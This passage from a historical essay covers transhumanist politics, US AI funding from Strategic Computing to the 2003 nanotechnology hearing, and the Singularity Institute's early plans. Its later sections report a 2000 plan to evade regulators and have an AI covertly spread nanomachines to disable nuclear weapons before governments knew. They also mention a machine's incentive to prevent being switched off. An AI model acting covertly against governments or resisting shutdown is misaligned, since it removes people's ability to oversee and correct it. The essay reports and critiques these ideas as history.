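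The less libertarian members asked for government action on biotechnology, jobs and access, but hardly at all on superintelligence. Libertarian belief therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since people without it called for almost as little action on superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because many of the association's members had come through the Extropians' list, and they may have kept its distrust of bans even if they rejected its economics.

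They were probably silent partly because many of them did not take superintelligence very seriously as a near prospect. Hughes describes transhumanists who dismissed it as a religious belief in a "TechnoRapture", and he reports that 40 per cent of the technoprogressives in a survey of his institute's audience were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism, the belief in a coming singularity. People who distrusted the idea had no reason to ask for laws about it, and those who believed in it most strongly often saw little use for laws. Regulation was an obvious request only to people who believed both that superintelligence was coming and that governments could manage technology.

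The surveys suggest that some left-wing transhumanists took the singularity seriously. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (2008), Jesse Reynolds, a critic of the movement who wrote for a group concerned with genetic technologies, reported that almost a third of respondents to the association's 2007 survey expected technology to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". If opinion on this did not vary with politics, about a third of the left-wing members expected it too. Reynolds took the answer as an admission that members were promoting something they expected to be terrible. The question is too vague to support that reading, since "cataclysmic" can simply mean violent and sudden, and members may have been thinking of nanotechnology or life extension. In Hughes's 2013 survey, 58 per cent of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, against 45 per cent of everyone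 else, and Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden rupture appealed to an old revolutionary tradition. So neither disbelief in superintelligence nor dislike of the state can explain all of the left's silence. Some of these members may have expected the singularity and looked forward to it.

### Readings of the ideology

Scholars and critics have disagreed about whether libertarianism is part of transhumanism itself or only a view held by the people who first organised it. Goertzel thought the combination of the two made the Extropians distinctive. Paulina Borsook, who wrote for *Wired*, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and accused the movement of selfishness, elitism and escapism. Hughes went further and argued that the singularity suited libertarians because it made politics unnecessary. His best evidence is a remark by Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board.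 When a critic asked about the social consequences of intelligent robots, Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". His remark about taxes at the NASA symposium shows that he was not always so indifferent.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, proposed a broader reading in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these seven movements share members and ideas, descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, and motivate today's race to build artificial general intelligence. In their account, people who hoped for a superhuman future had a reason to build such a system, and the danger of extinction gave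 them a further reason to build it first. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with limited, defined purposes that engineers can test.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), after Torres had begun using the acronym but before the joint paper came out. They compared the bundle to a conspiracy theory and defended a long tradition of left-wing hopes for technology. Sandberg had made a similar point in 1994, writing that transhumanism had no fixed political niche and that people attached it to the politics they already held. He thought the libertarian version dominated the Internet because it was better at organising its followers.

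The membership figures support Sandberg on this point. Gebru and Torres are right that the groups share people and ideas, and the Extropians' mailing list is the clearest example. But their account is much less useful for predicting what a member would want from government, because even among transhumanists it covers both Burch, who counted socialists among the movement's enemies, and Hughes, who wanted the state to regulate and subsidise the movement's technologies.

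## What the US government wanted from AI, from the AI winter to a 2003 hearing

While transhumanists disagreed about what the state should do with new technology, the US government had its own plans for AI. In the decade before Vinge spoke to NASA's engineers, it spent about a billion dollars trying to build intelligent machines. It failed, and officials settled for more modest uses of AI in the same years that people on the Extropians' list began to argue about superintelligence.

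### The Strategic Computing programme

Most public money for American AI research came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for risky new technology. In October 1983 DARPA announced a programme to create "machine intelligence technology". The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), describes a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. The radar tracked aircraft automatically, and the enemy sent planes in groups of four that flew off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could reprogram the computer, and programmers at home needed several days to write and deliver the change.

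DARPA wanted computers that could cope with such surprises on their own, and it chose one military use for each service. The army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the air force an electronic "associate" that helped a pilot plan a mission and watch for threats, and the navy a system that helped the commander of a carrier group manage a battle. The staff expected some machines to work with no human help. They thought a defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automation, because people would react too slowly. They complained that existing computers were rigid, whereas Vinge feared ten years later that a machine might become too capable for anyone to confine.

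Some computer scientists objected at the time. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded in California in the early 1980s, warned that commanders might trust unreliable programs with decisions about nuclear war. People who worked with computers could therefore organise politically over AI, though they worried that the machines were not intelligent enough.

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, attribute the programme to four things coming together. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances. Ronald Reagan was raising defence spending. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was effective at selling Kahn's plans. And Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a state effort to take the lead in advanced computing, which alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did.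 DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its funding before the historians had finished, so the book is not an official account.

Kahn and his colleagues believed that if the United States did not take the opportunity, other countries would. Vinge later used the same kind of rivalry to argue that no ban on superintelligence could hold, while DARPA treated it as a reason to spend. The agency estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, with spending rising from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986. By Roland and Shiman's count, it had spent $1,000,417,775.68 by 1993.

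The self-driving vehicle shows how far the aims exceeded the technology. To follow a road, the vehicle had to find trees, boulders and ditches in a stream of camera images. DARPA estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 managed 30 to 40 million. The new computer would have to be hundreds or thousands of times faster and fit into 15 cubic feet.

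### The end of the expert-systems boom

For reasoning, DARPA relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A medical expert system might contain a rule that a certain infection is likely if a patient has a fever and a particular test result. Each system covered one subject, and writing the rules was slow. DARPA wanted a generic expert system that a user could load with knowledge from any field.

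In 1984 DARPA gave $1.3 million to IntelliCorp, a struggling genetic-engineering firm that had turned to software, and hired Teknowledge, a start-up founded by Stanford researchers, for $1.8 million over two years. Both contracts grew later, but neither company produced a generic system. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's project, concluded that developers would have to supply much of the intelligence themselves in the near term.

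Meanwhile, the commercial market for AI was failing. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers favoured. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon did the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Customers also found that a small change in knowledge or practice could make an expert system useless. AI researchers had expected trouble. According to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, the term "AI winter" first appeared in 1984 as the topic of a debate at their annual meeting.

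In the autumn of 1987, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He called the leaders of AI projects one at a time into a hotel dining hall, where each had to stand at the far end and justify his funding in 15 minutes or less. Richard Fikes of IntelliCorp called the process "Kafkaesque". Schwartz let the two expert-system contracts run down and made clear that he would not renew them.

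He had a theoretical reason for his doubts. In an encyclopedia article that year, he argued that AI had found no unifying principles of intelligence, and that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks. He thought AI might require many separate systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning. If he was right, Good's intelligence explosion was very unlikely, because a collection of special tricks would not give a machine the general ability to design its successor. The official who controlled much of the country's AI budget disagreed with the circle about the nature of intelligence as well as dates.

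The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) contains figures for federal spending on AI research between 1984 and 1988, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Strategic Computing | Other federal AI research | Total | Share for applied research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 57 | 106 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63 | 94 | 157 | 60% |
| 1986 | 116 | 136 | 252 | 68% |
| 1987 | 92 | 165 | 257 | 67% |
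| 1988 | 115 | 159 | 274 | 69% |

The AI winter began in the market and reached the government later. Federal spending on AI was still rising a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The Wikipedia timeline dates the cancellation of Strategic Computing's new AI spending to 1988, and contracts that DARPA had already signed probably kept the total up for a while. The clearest change in these years was a shift towards practical uses, with applied research taking more than two-thirds of the money by 1988.

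### What the government paid for in the 1990s

Strategic Computing did better with hardware than with AI. DARPA helped produce working massively parallel computers, in which many processors share a task. Stephen Squires, who led this effort, gradually dropped the goal of machine intelligence and pursued a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office into one for software and one for hardware. The new aim was "high performance computing" for problems such as weather prediction. For 1992 the White House requested $638 million for this across all agencies, more than twice what the government had spent on AI research in 1988.

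Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, three months after Vinge's talk. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed".

Some of the people involved thought on a grand scale. When the two historians first met Squires, in November 1992, he told them that the world was in a "Seldon crisis", a term from Isaac Asimov's novels about the fall of a galactic empire. They took him to mean that he and his colleagues were bringing in a new era of civilisation. But he believed in faster computers, and his office no longer tried to build a mind. Vinge might not have seen this as a retreat, because he expected superhuman intelligence to follow once hardware had passed the power of the brain, and the government was still paying for better hardware.

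The best-known success of the period was in military logistics. In 1990, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, DARPA's contractors built a program to schedule the movement of troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. The contractors Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) documented the system for the agency in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*. Victor Reis, who directed DARPA in 1990 and 1991, claimed that within months it had repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. Reis was judging his own agency's spending and had an interest in a large figure. Still, DART was the kind of AI the government could use. It solved one type of planning problem quickly, and no one expected it to do anything else.

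Spending of this kind continued throughout the decade. The National Research Council reports that DARPA's main programme for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. The agency's budget for basic information sciences, which included some AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Civilian agencies also funded AI. *Total AI-Related R&D Funding Between NIH and NSF Grew*, a summary of an OECD study published by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the AI-related research of the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation at $100 million in 2001. These figures cover different agencies and definitions, so they do not form a trend, but they show that the government kept funding AI.

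AI also survived in the market. By the late 1990s, North American customers spent roughly $250 million a year on expert systems, and more than 12,000 were in use. Other AI methods were built into larger products, such as the assistant in Microsoft's Office 97 that guessed when a user needed help. Officials and customers could find such products worth buying without thinking about superintelligence.

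This evidence supports the explanation that the government took no interest in superintelligence, as long as general AI is distinguished from other kinds of AI. The government had pursued human-like machines for a decade and lost confidence in them. After 1993 it had no large programme with that goal, so no office was responsible for superintelligence.

### The hearing of 9 April 2003

Congress did discuss superhuman intelligence once in these years, during a hearing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The government already funded nanotechnology research, and the House Committee on Science was considering a bill, H.R. 766, to expand and coordinate it. On 9 April 2003 the committee heard from four witnesses about the technology's social effects. The staff's briefing, printed in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003),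 cited Bill Joy's article against dangerous technologies and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt people. The staff noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's fears as science fiction, but credited him with starting a debate.

Two of the witnesses had long predicted radical change. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind, had written *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a popular book about computers that surpass people. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, which she founded with Drexler and others in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. The others were Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University who studied the health effects of very small particles, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

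Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, used his five minutes to talk about intelligence, which he called "the most explosive thing in the universe". He said that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear weapons and the need for a system to stop their spread. American troops took central Baghdad on the day of the hearing, and Sherman described the Iraq war as a technology control project. He said that people who thought only fools wanted to control science should talk to the soldiers who were doing it. Vinge had argued that governments could not hold back a technology they feared, but Sherman's examples were of governments that had tried, with great effort and mixed success.

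He then asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. He advised them to choose a number too large to be held to, because "we will forget your answer in less than a decade". Kurzweil said 26 years and Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30, and expressed surprise that the question had come up in Congress. Winner said, "I hope never". He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that research was heading towards a successor to the human species, and asked why public money should pay for it.

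Kurzweil disagreed with Winner. He said some people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, so what was coming would "not be a successor species but really an enhancement of our human species". Colvin later agreed with Kurzweil, but she thought the subject was too distant to study accurately and preferred to spend money on research into the effects of particles that people were already breathing and putting on their skin.

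If Kurzweil was right, a government would have no separate being to control. But Sherman had just cited Kurzweil's prediction that a non-biological intelligence would surpass people in about thirty years, once engineers had copied the workings of the human brain. Such a machine could be separate from any person. Vinge also preferred enhancement, but he had at least admitted that enhanced people might be dangerous.

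Kurzweil also had a chance to ask for regulation, and he asked for little. He supported stronger health and environmental rules for new particles and thought research proposals should address their own dangers. Against deliberate misuse, he recommended heavy spending on defensive technology modeled on antivirus software, and he complained that the approval process for medicines slowed down defenders while terrorists ignored it. When Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, said that panels of social scientists would inject bureaucracy into science, Kurzweil said he shared the concern about "undue bureaucracy and regulation" but wanted open debate. Kurzweil was forecasting decades of gradual merging between people and machines, which left plenty of time for laws. His testimony therefore counts against the idea that people didn't ask for laws only because they believed in a hard takeoff.

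### Sherman's amendment and the 2003 Act

Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, proposed reserving 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget for research on social and ethical questions, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports that the committee rejected the proposal. Sherman called the vote shortsighted and said the technology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons".

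He had more success changing the bill's wording. His amendment added the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns the research programme had to address, and the House passed the bill with that phrase in May. George W. Bush signed the final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, on 3 December 2003. It omits the phrase but requires the programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. Congress also ordered a study of responsible development that would cover AI.

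American law mentioned superhuman AI in 2003, more than a decade before most politicians had heard of the subject. But the Act gave no agency the power to license, inspect or forbid anything. It also covered only AI that came out of nanotechnology, so it would not have applied to programmers who wrote a seed AI on ordinary computers.

Sherman raised the subject again in December 2007, in a keynote speech at a conference on healthcare technology, and he updated the text in October 2013. *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007) opened with a saying he had heard from Peterson at the hearing, that any forecast for 30 years ahead must be wrong if it does not sound like science fiction. Sherman said the experts had agreed in 2003 on roughly 25 years, which overstates their agreement, since Colvin had said 45 and Winner had declined to give a number. He also described Good's intelligence explosion,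 without naming it, as "a positive feedback loop".

By then Sherman chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear nonproliferation, and he considered engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He said he had urged DARPA to build useful computers that lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition, by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to act on the world to satisfy it. He hoped people could have the benefits of supercomputers without creating a new level of intelligence, and then "pause and decide" whether to create one. Some of this may come from the later revision, since one footnote cites a 2008 essay.

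Sherman told The Hill that a computer is not self-aware unless it demands the minimum wage, and he worried more about genetic engineers, whose raw material already wants to survive. Yudkowsky, by contrast, worried about goals of any kind. A machine whose only task is to solve an equation is less likely to solve it if it is switched off, so it may have reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct. Both men wanted designers to consider what a machine would want before making it more intelligent. Sherman's speech, which is still on his official website, calls on philosophers, scientists and theologians to study the question but proposes no law.

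### Why nanotechnology had guidelines and AI did not

Besides a forecast, Peterson brought to the hearing a set of safety rules that the Foresight Institute had drafted for molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical building of large objects atom by atom. The main danger was a machine that copies itself out of control. The Foresight Guidelines, which began at a workshop in 1999, stated that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. One way to ensure this was to make them depend on a fuel that does not exist in nature. Kurzweil praised the guidelines to the committee, and Peterson invited criticism of them.

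In her written testimony she rejected bans and moratoriums for the same reason as Vinge, but drew a different conclusion. She argued that a project to build molecular machines would have to be large for now, and so easy to watch, but that better tools would later allow smaller projects in places that were hard to monitor. She therefore proposed that the democracies soon start an open international programme, along with research on how to verify arms control. She estimated that the programme could succeed in 10 to 15 years. She also asked for a panel of impartial physicists to decide whether molecular manufacturing was possible. The Act included a feasibility study, but it covered "molecular self-assembly", a narrower idea that chemists already worked on.

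The Foresight Institute was a small nonprofit with the same libertarian and transhumanist friends as the Extropians, and Drexler took part in their mailing list. It still wrote rules, sent its president to Congress, and asked the government to organise a project and prepare to verify a treaty. So neither small size nor libertarian friends made political work impossible. The Singularity Institute was younger and poorer, which may explain why it had no witness at the 2003 hearing, but not why nobody in the circle even drafted safety rules for legislators to discuss.

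Part of the reason was that nanotechnology had a federal budget. Congress was about to authorise billions of dollars for it, so the committee could ask about its consequences. The government had no programme to build superhuman intelligence, so Sherman had to raise the subject in a debate about nanotechnology. Members and witnesses also returned several times to genetically modified food, which Europeans had rejected, and hoped that early public discussion would spare nanotechnology the same fate. AI companies, which were selling scheduling software in 2003, had no such backlash to fear.

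Offering funding does not guarantee that researchers will apply, however. In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited research on the social implications of nanotechnology, but it received few proposals and funded none. A similar invitation about AI might have drawn even fewer proposals.

It was also easier to write rules for replicators than for a seed AI. A designer can stop a replicator from spreading by building it to need an artificial fuel, and an inspector can check the design. Peterson could offer Congress a finished draft of such rules. The equivalent rule for a seed AI would forbid a program to improve itself without limit, but the Singularity Institute hoped to build exactly such a program. Yudkowsky proposed giving the machine benevolent goals instead, but nobody knew how to do that, so AI theorists had no method to put in a guideline.

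They could still have asked the government to fund work on that problem, as Peterson asked it to settle whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Sherman wanted such questions funded and had offered the witnesses lunch. Bill Hibbard, who argued for regulation on SL4 that same year, says its members treated regulation as interference. He was arguing against them, and his remark is about regulation in general, not the hearing. But it fits Yudkowsky's plan to build a Friendly AI first, which gave its supporters little reason to want a federal study of the ethical issues.

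## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a safe AI first, 2000–2001

The plan to build the first superintelligence privately predates the Singularity Institute, which adopted it. Yudkowsky dated the idea to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he saw a path from a new programming language to a self-improving AI. He published *The Plan to Singularity* online on 1 January 2000. In it he explained what his supporters should do if a government took an interest in them, a question that neither Vinge nor the commentators on Vinge's paper had addressed.

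### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI or any other technology to kill everyone. He expected that once states could build weapons molecule by molecule, they would rush to develop military uses, blackmail or attack each other, and slide into a war that might end all life on Earth. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, in 2040. Each guess assumed that nobody made a special effort to speed up that technology and that none of the others came first. AI would therefore come ten years too late, but he thought it was relatively easy to accelerate. He set a target of 2010 for AI and said that 2005 would be better.

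These dates gave him a reason to oppose any slowing of AI, whatever he thought of the state. If nanotechnological war is due in 2010, a law that delays AI until 2025 comes too late to protect anyone from it. He did not ask governments to prepare arms control for nanotechnology, as Peterson would in 2003, because he held that "attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage". He also advised supporters not to get sidetracked into politics, however strongly they felt.

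Yudkowsky planned to speed up AI by making it profitable. Volunteers would write Flare, a programming language, and Aicore, a general framework for AI programs, and anyone could use and change the code for free. Companies would adopt these tools because they made software cheaper to write and correct, and each company would have a motive to improve them. After some years the AI would understand programs well enough to rewrite its own code, and a research team would use it to build the seed AI. He allowed about four years to start an AI "gold rush" and six for everything else.

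In 1998 he had imagined a Manhattan Project. Now he was not counting on the government even for funding. He expected almost all of the money in the early and middle years to come from wealthy individuals, mostly in Silicon Valley, and from private foundations.

### What to do about politicians

Yudkowsky thought the easiest and safest path would need rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, and chief executives who did not object to using AI. Companies that rented out supercomputers would need to believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. He also wanted "no interference from politicians", no fashionable television programmes about the singularity, and the enemies of technology to be worrying about something else. He thought this was probably too much to hope for, because it required that almost nobody outside a technophile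 minority hear of the singularity and believe in it.

He therefore wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if legislators passed them. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue. He expected smaller measures, such as an end to government funding or a duty to disclose research. He also thought a few laws, which he preferred not to describe, were plausible and might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He recommended keeping copies of everything in several other countries, so that nobody could stop the project from leaving. If legislators understood that a ban would only send the work abroad, he thought there was "some slight chance" that they would see reason. If they banned AI anyway, the programmers might have to go underground,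 give up their public organisation and submit code anonymously with encryption.

He thought these precautions were unlikely to be needed, and said that nobody had to be ready to disappear at a moment's notice. He worried more about patents. The plan had 16 kilobytes on patents and 4 on all other opposition, according to *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message that announced it to the Extropians' list. A US patent lasted 20 years, so anyone who patented a necessary algorithm could block the project until after the war he expected. His last resort was again to go abroad, where anonymous programmers would write the disputed parts.

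Yudkowsky also planned the final stage so that officials would have little to notice. In an earlier version of the plan, the final program would have run on computers all over the Internet, but he dropped this largely because it made a "tempting target" for regulators and protesters. Instead the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars. He expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, and then to develop nanotechnology within about two days, or two weeks at most. Tiny machines would spread unseen, and the singularity would "reveal itself" only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

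If this had worked, every government would have learned of the event after it was over. Yudkowsky saw an ethical question in leaving ordinary people out, but he considered it largely moot because the idea of the singularity would reach them sooner or later anyway. He also allowed that the takeoff might be slower than he expected. If the AI stalled near human level, the institute would have to "grit our teeth", announce what it had made and hope for the best. He did not say he would then ask a government for anything.

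Yudkowsky also wanted to keep the state out of choosing the machine's goals. He argued that the deep policy questions about the singularity were "ultimately, engineering questions", and that nobody should have the power to settle them by command or vote, not even the institute's own board, a democracy of his supporters or a "planetary plebiscite". He asked why, if the board could decide, the government could not. He most feared a board that lost its nerve at the last minute and demanded unworkable safety rules. But choosing goals for a machine that can disarm every state is a choice about values, and skill in programming gives nobody special authority over values. Yudkowsky thought it sufficient that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

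### From open source to a private team

After founding the institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan declaring much of it obsolete. The note is undated, but he last changed the page in April 2001. He wrote that the institute did not currently plan to use open-source development, that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages, and that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might need fewer resources. If the problem turned out to be harder, the old plan would still serve as a fallback.

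This was secrecy only in a narrow sense. The team would keep its code to itself, but Yudkowsky did not mention regulators, rivals or misuse as reasons, and the institute went on publishing its ideas. It released a short book on the design of a seed AI in May 2001 and a longer one on Friendly AI in June. In July it launched the programming language Flare as an open-source project, though it shelved the language within a year. In the original plan, Yudkowsky had wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries, because he thought secrets seldom helped anyone except the people who kept them. The most secretive part of the plan, the quiet final run, was already there when he still meant to give the code away.

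Nevertheless, the change made the project harder to watch, because officials can find a public project with thousands of volunteers more easily than a few programmers with private code. It also weakened a safeguard against the institute itself. Under the open-source plan, engineers who thought the board was ruining the AI could have taken the code and started again elsewhere, and outsiders could have read the code and objected instead of having to trust the people who wrote it.

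### The institute's people and money

According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, Yudkowsky met his co-founder Brian Atkins, an Internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' list. The institute meant to build the first superintelligence, but it had one full-time employee for more than three and a half years, until it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004.

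By Yudkowsky's own estimates, that was barely a start. He guessed in the plan that the work would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for two programmers. With about $10 million the institute could hire development teams and professional writers, and with $100 million to $1 billion it "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". His point of comparison was the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff two years later.

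Four years after its founding, the Singularity Institute was still near the bottom of this scale. The gifts that Emerson listed for March and April 2004 totaled about $9,200, which would be about $55,000 a year if those months were typical. A three-month appeal later that year raised $35,000.

Even a richer institute would not have lobbied for rules on AI. Yudkowsky put off politics until the institute had $100 million or more. It might then "meddle" in patent matters and in government hearings on biotechnology, and a separate organisation could do the lobbying. He wrote that charities lose their status if they lobby, although US law allows them a limited amount. The institute did have some political contacts. In October 2004 Peterson, who had testified to Congress the year before, joined its advisory board.

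The institute did try to influence public opinion. In 2004 it prepared a website, *3 Laws Unsafe*, for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The institute wanted to persuade viewers that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not make real machines safe. Yudkowsky had worried about those laws for years because he expected politicians to enact something like them.

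### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000, three months after Yudkowsky published his plan, Bill Joy, a much better-known programmer, argued for the opposite in his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he expected robots eventually to surpass human intelligence. He argued that these technologies differed from earlier ones because their products could copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them without the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons require.

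Joy cited two precedents for relinquishment: the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, and the later treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He thought that checking compliance would be difficult but possible, and that it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct for scientists and engineers like the Hippocratic oath. Joy was therefore asking for arms control that would cover superintelligent machines, which nobody in the circle had proposed.

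Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, became one of his chief opponents. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as the Foresight guidelines' limits on replicators, but rejected abandoning whole fields, which he argued would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground to less responsible people. Max More replied to Joy in the essay "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". He thought a general halt would be unworkable, and also wrong because new technology could save people from disease and ageing.

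More's moral argument is strongest for genetic engineering, where a ban would deny identifiable patients treatment. It applies to superintelligence only if the machine does what people want, and Joy doubted that it would. Kurzweil's argument about work being driven underground resembles Vinge's and depends on how much equipment a hidden project needs, which nobody knew for AI in 2000.

### The policy chapter of "Creating Friendly AI"

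Yudkowsky (2001) replied to Joy a year later in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which spent about 200 pages on how to build a machine with benevolent goals before turning to policy. He marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He now gave more weight to the danger from AI itself. He cited Bostrom's list of eleven sudden disasters that could end intelligent life on Earth, ranked by probability. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth.

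Yudkowsky still thought delay was dangerous, mainly because the price of computing was falling. With little computing power, only a genius could build an AI. With a great deal, an ordinary programmer might do it, and eventually someone might do it by accident. But more computing power does not obviously make it easier to give the machine good goals. Suppose that building an AI takes 100 points of ability this year and 10 fewer each year, while making it Friendly always takes 70. For three years, anyone who can build an AI can also make it Friendly. After five years, someone with only 50 points can build one but cannot make it Friendly. In this example, a law that delayed the first AI from the second year to the fifth would increase the danger. He concluded that the best time for a Friendly AI was soon after AI first became possible.

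The conclusion follows only if the 70 stays fixed. Yudkowsky himself distinguished the ability needed to invent a theory of Friendliness from the ability needed to apply one. Applying a published theory should take less talent, so a delay is useful if people spend it on the theory. The institute later acted on this view. In May 2004 Emerson reported a policy of not starting any project that might endanger humanity until someone had proved that the result would be good. The theory of Friendliness was not ready, so the institute waited, although Yudkowsky had argued that no law should impose such a delay on everyone.

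### Against regulation

Yudkowsky's first objection to regulation was that one factor already favoured safety, since the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most able to solve the problems of Friendly AI. He asked why a committee that could not build an AI should be able to make one Friendly. In his view, a review board would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and it would do harm if it imposed its ideas on all the other projects.

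This argument equates ability with care. A brilliant team may understand the danger and still skip precautions to finish first, or may not believe in the danger at all. Yudkowsky knew this, because he listed as a separate factor the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary. He also conceded that if funding mattered more than talent, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted the theory. He thought that once computing became extremely cheap, people might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". A licensing law could have limited the number of projects, but he did not consider one.

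Yudkowsky thought it more likely that politicians would pass bad rules. Almost every proposal he had heard would make some feature of an AI "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", as Asimov's laws do. He called this the adversarial attitude, because it assumes that the machine secretly wants to dominate people and that its makers must restrain it. He believed that an AI would have no such wish unless programmers gave it one, and that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, no restraint would save anyone. A legislator with this attitude would see the machine's ability to revise its own goals as a loophole to close, but Yudkowsky considered that ability essential because it allowed the machine to correct its makers' mistakes. He did not rule out that Congress could learn the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone relied on it.

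Yudkowsky was probably right about what legislators would have found plausible in 2001, but he considered only laws that would tell programmers how to design a mind. His objection is weaker against rules that do not depend on any theory of goals, such as a duty to report large projects or a limit on the computers they may use.

His argument about verification has the same limit. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a nanotechnological device encrypts its own blueprint, as one of the Foresight guidelines called for, but nobody can check in the same way whether programmers fooled themselves about their own motives while teaching a machine its values. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to one that required programmers to write modular code, or code in well-separated parts. Programmers who understood the idea would do it anyway, and the others would write code that only looked modular.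 He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could enforce and that would guarantee a Friendly AI.

Few safety laws could pass that test, since no building code guarantees that a building will stand. A ban on building any superintelligence would not have to define Friendliness. Inspectors would only have to recognise a forbidden project, though that is also difficult.

Yudkowsky also feared that politics would stop the theory from developing. He expected to improve his own work, and thought a law that fixed one version would replace free argument with political influence. He therefore preferred informal pressure from other researchers to formal requirements. The institute wrote guidelines on Friendly AI to accompany the book, as the Foresight Institute had done for nanotechnology, but meant AI projects to adopt them voluntarily. Yudkowsky also objected on ethical grounds that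 "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process and stops working as soon as somebody else makes the same claim.

### Against relinquishment, for selective support

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was worse because it was impossible. He distinguished technologies that matter when many people use them from those that matter as soon as anyone has them. Countries can keep cloning rare, and a few secret clones would change little, but a ban on self-improving AI has to prevent even the first one. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. If humanity could agree to stop AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep improving under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the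 number of components on a chip, and AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, later of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".

He challenged anyone who thought the improvement of computers could be stopped to try stopping nuclear weapons first, since they have few civilian uses. The challenge was fair, although most countries have never built nuclear weapons and no individual has built one alone.

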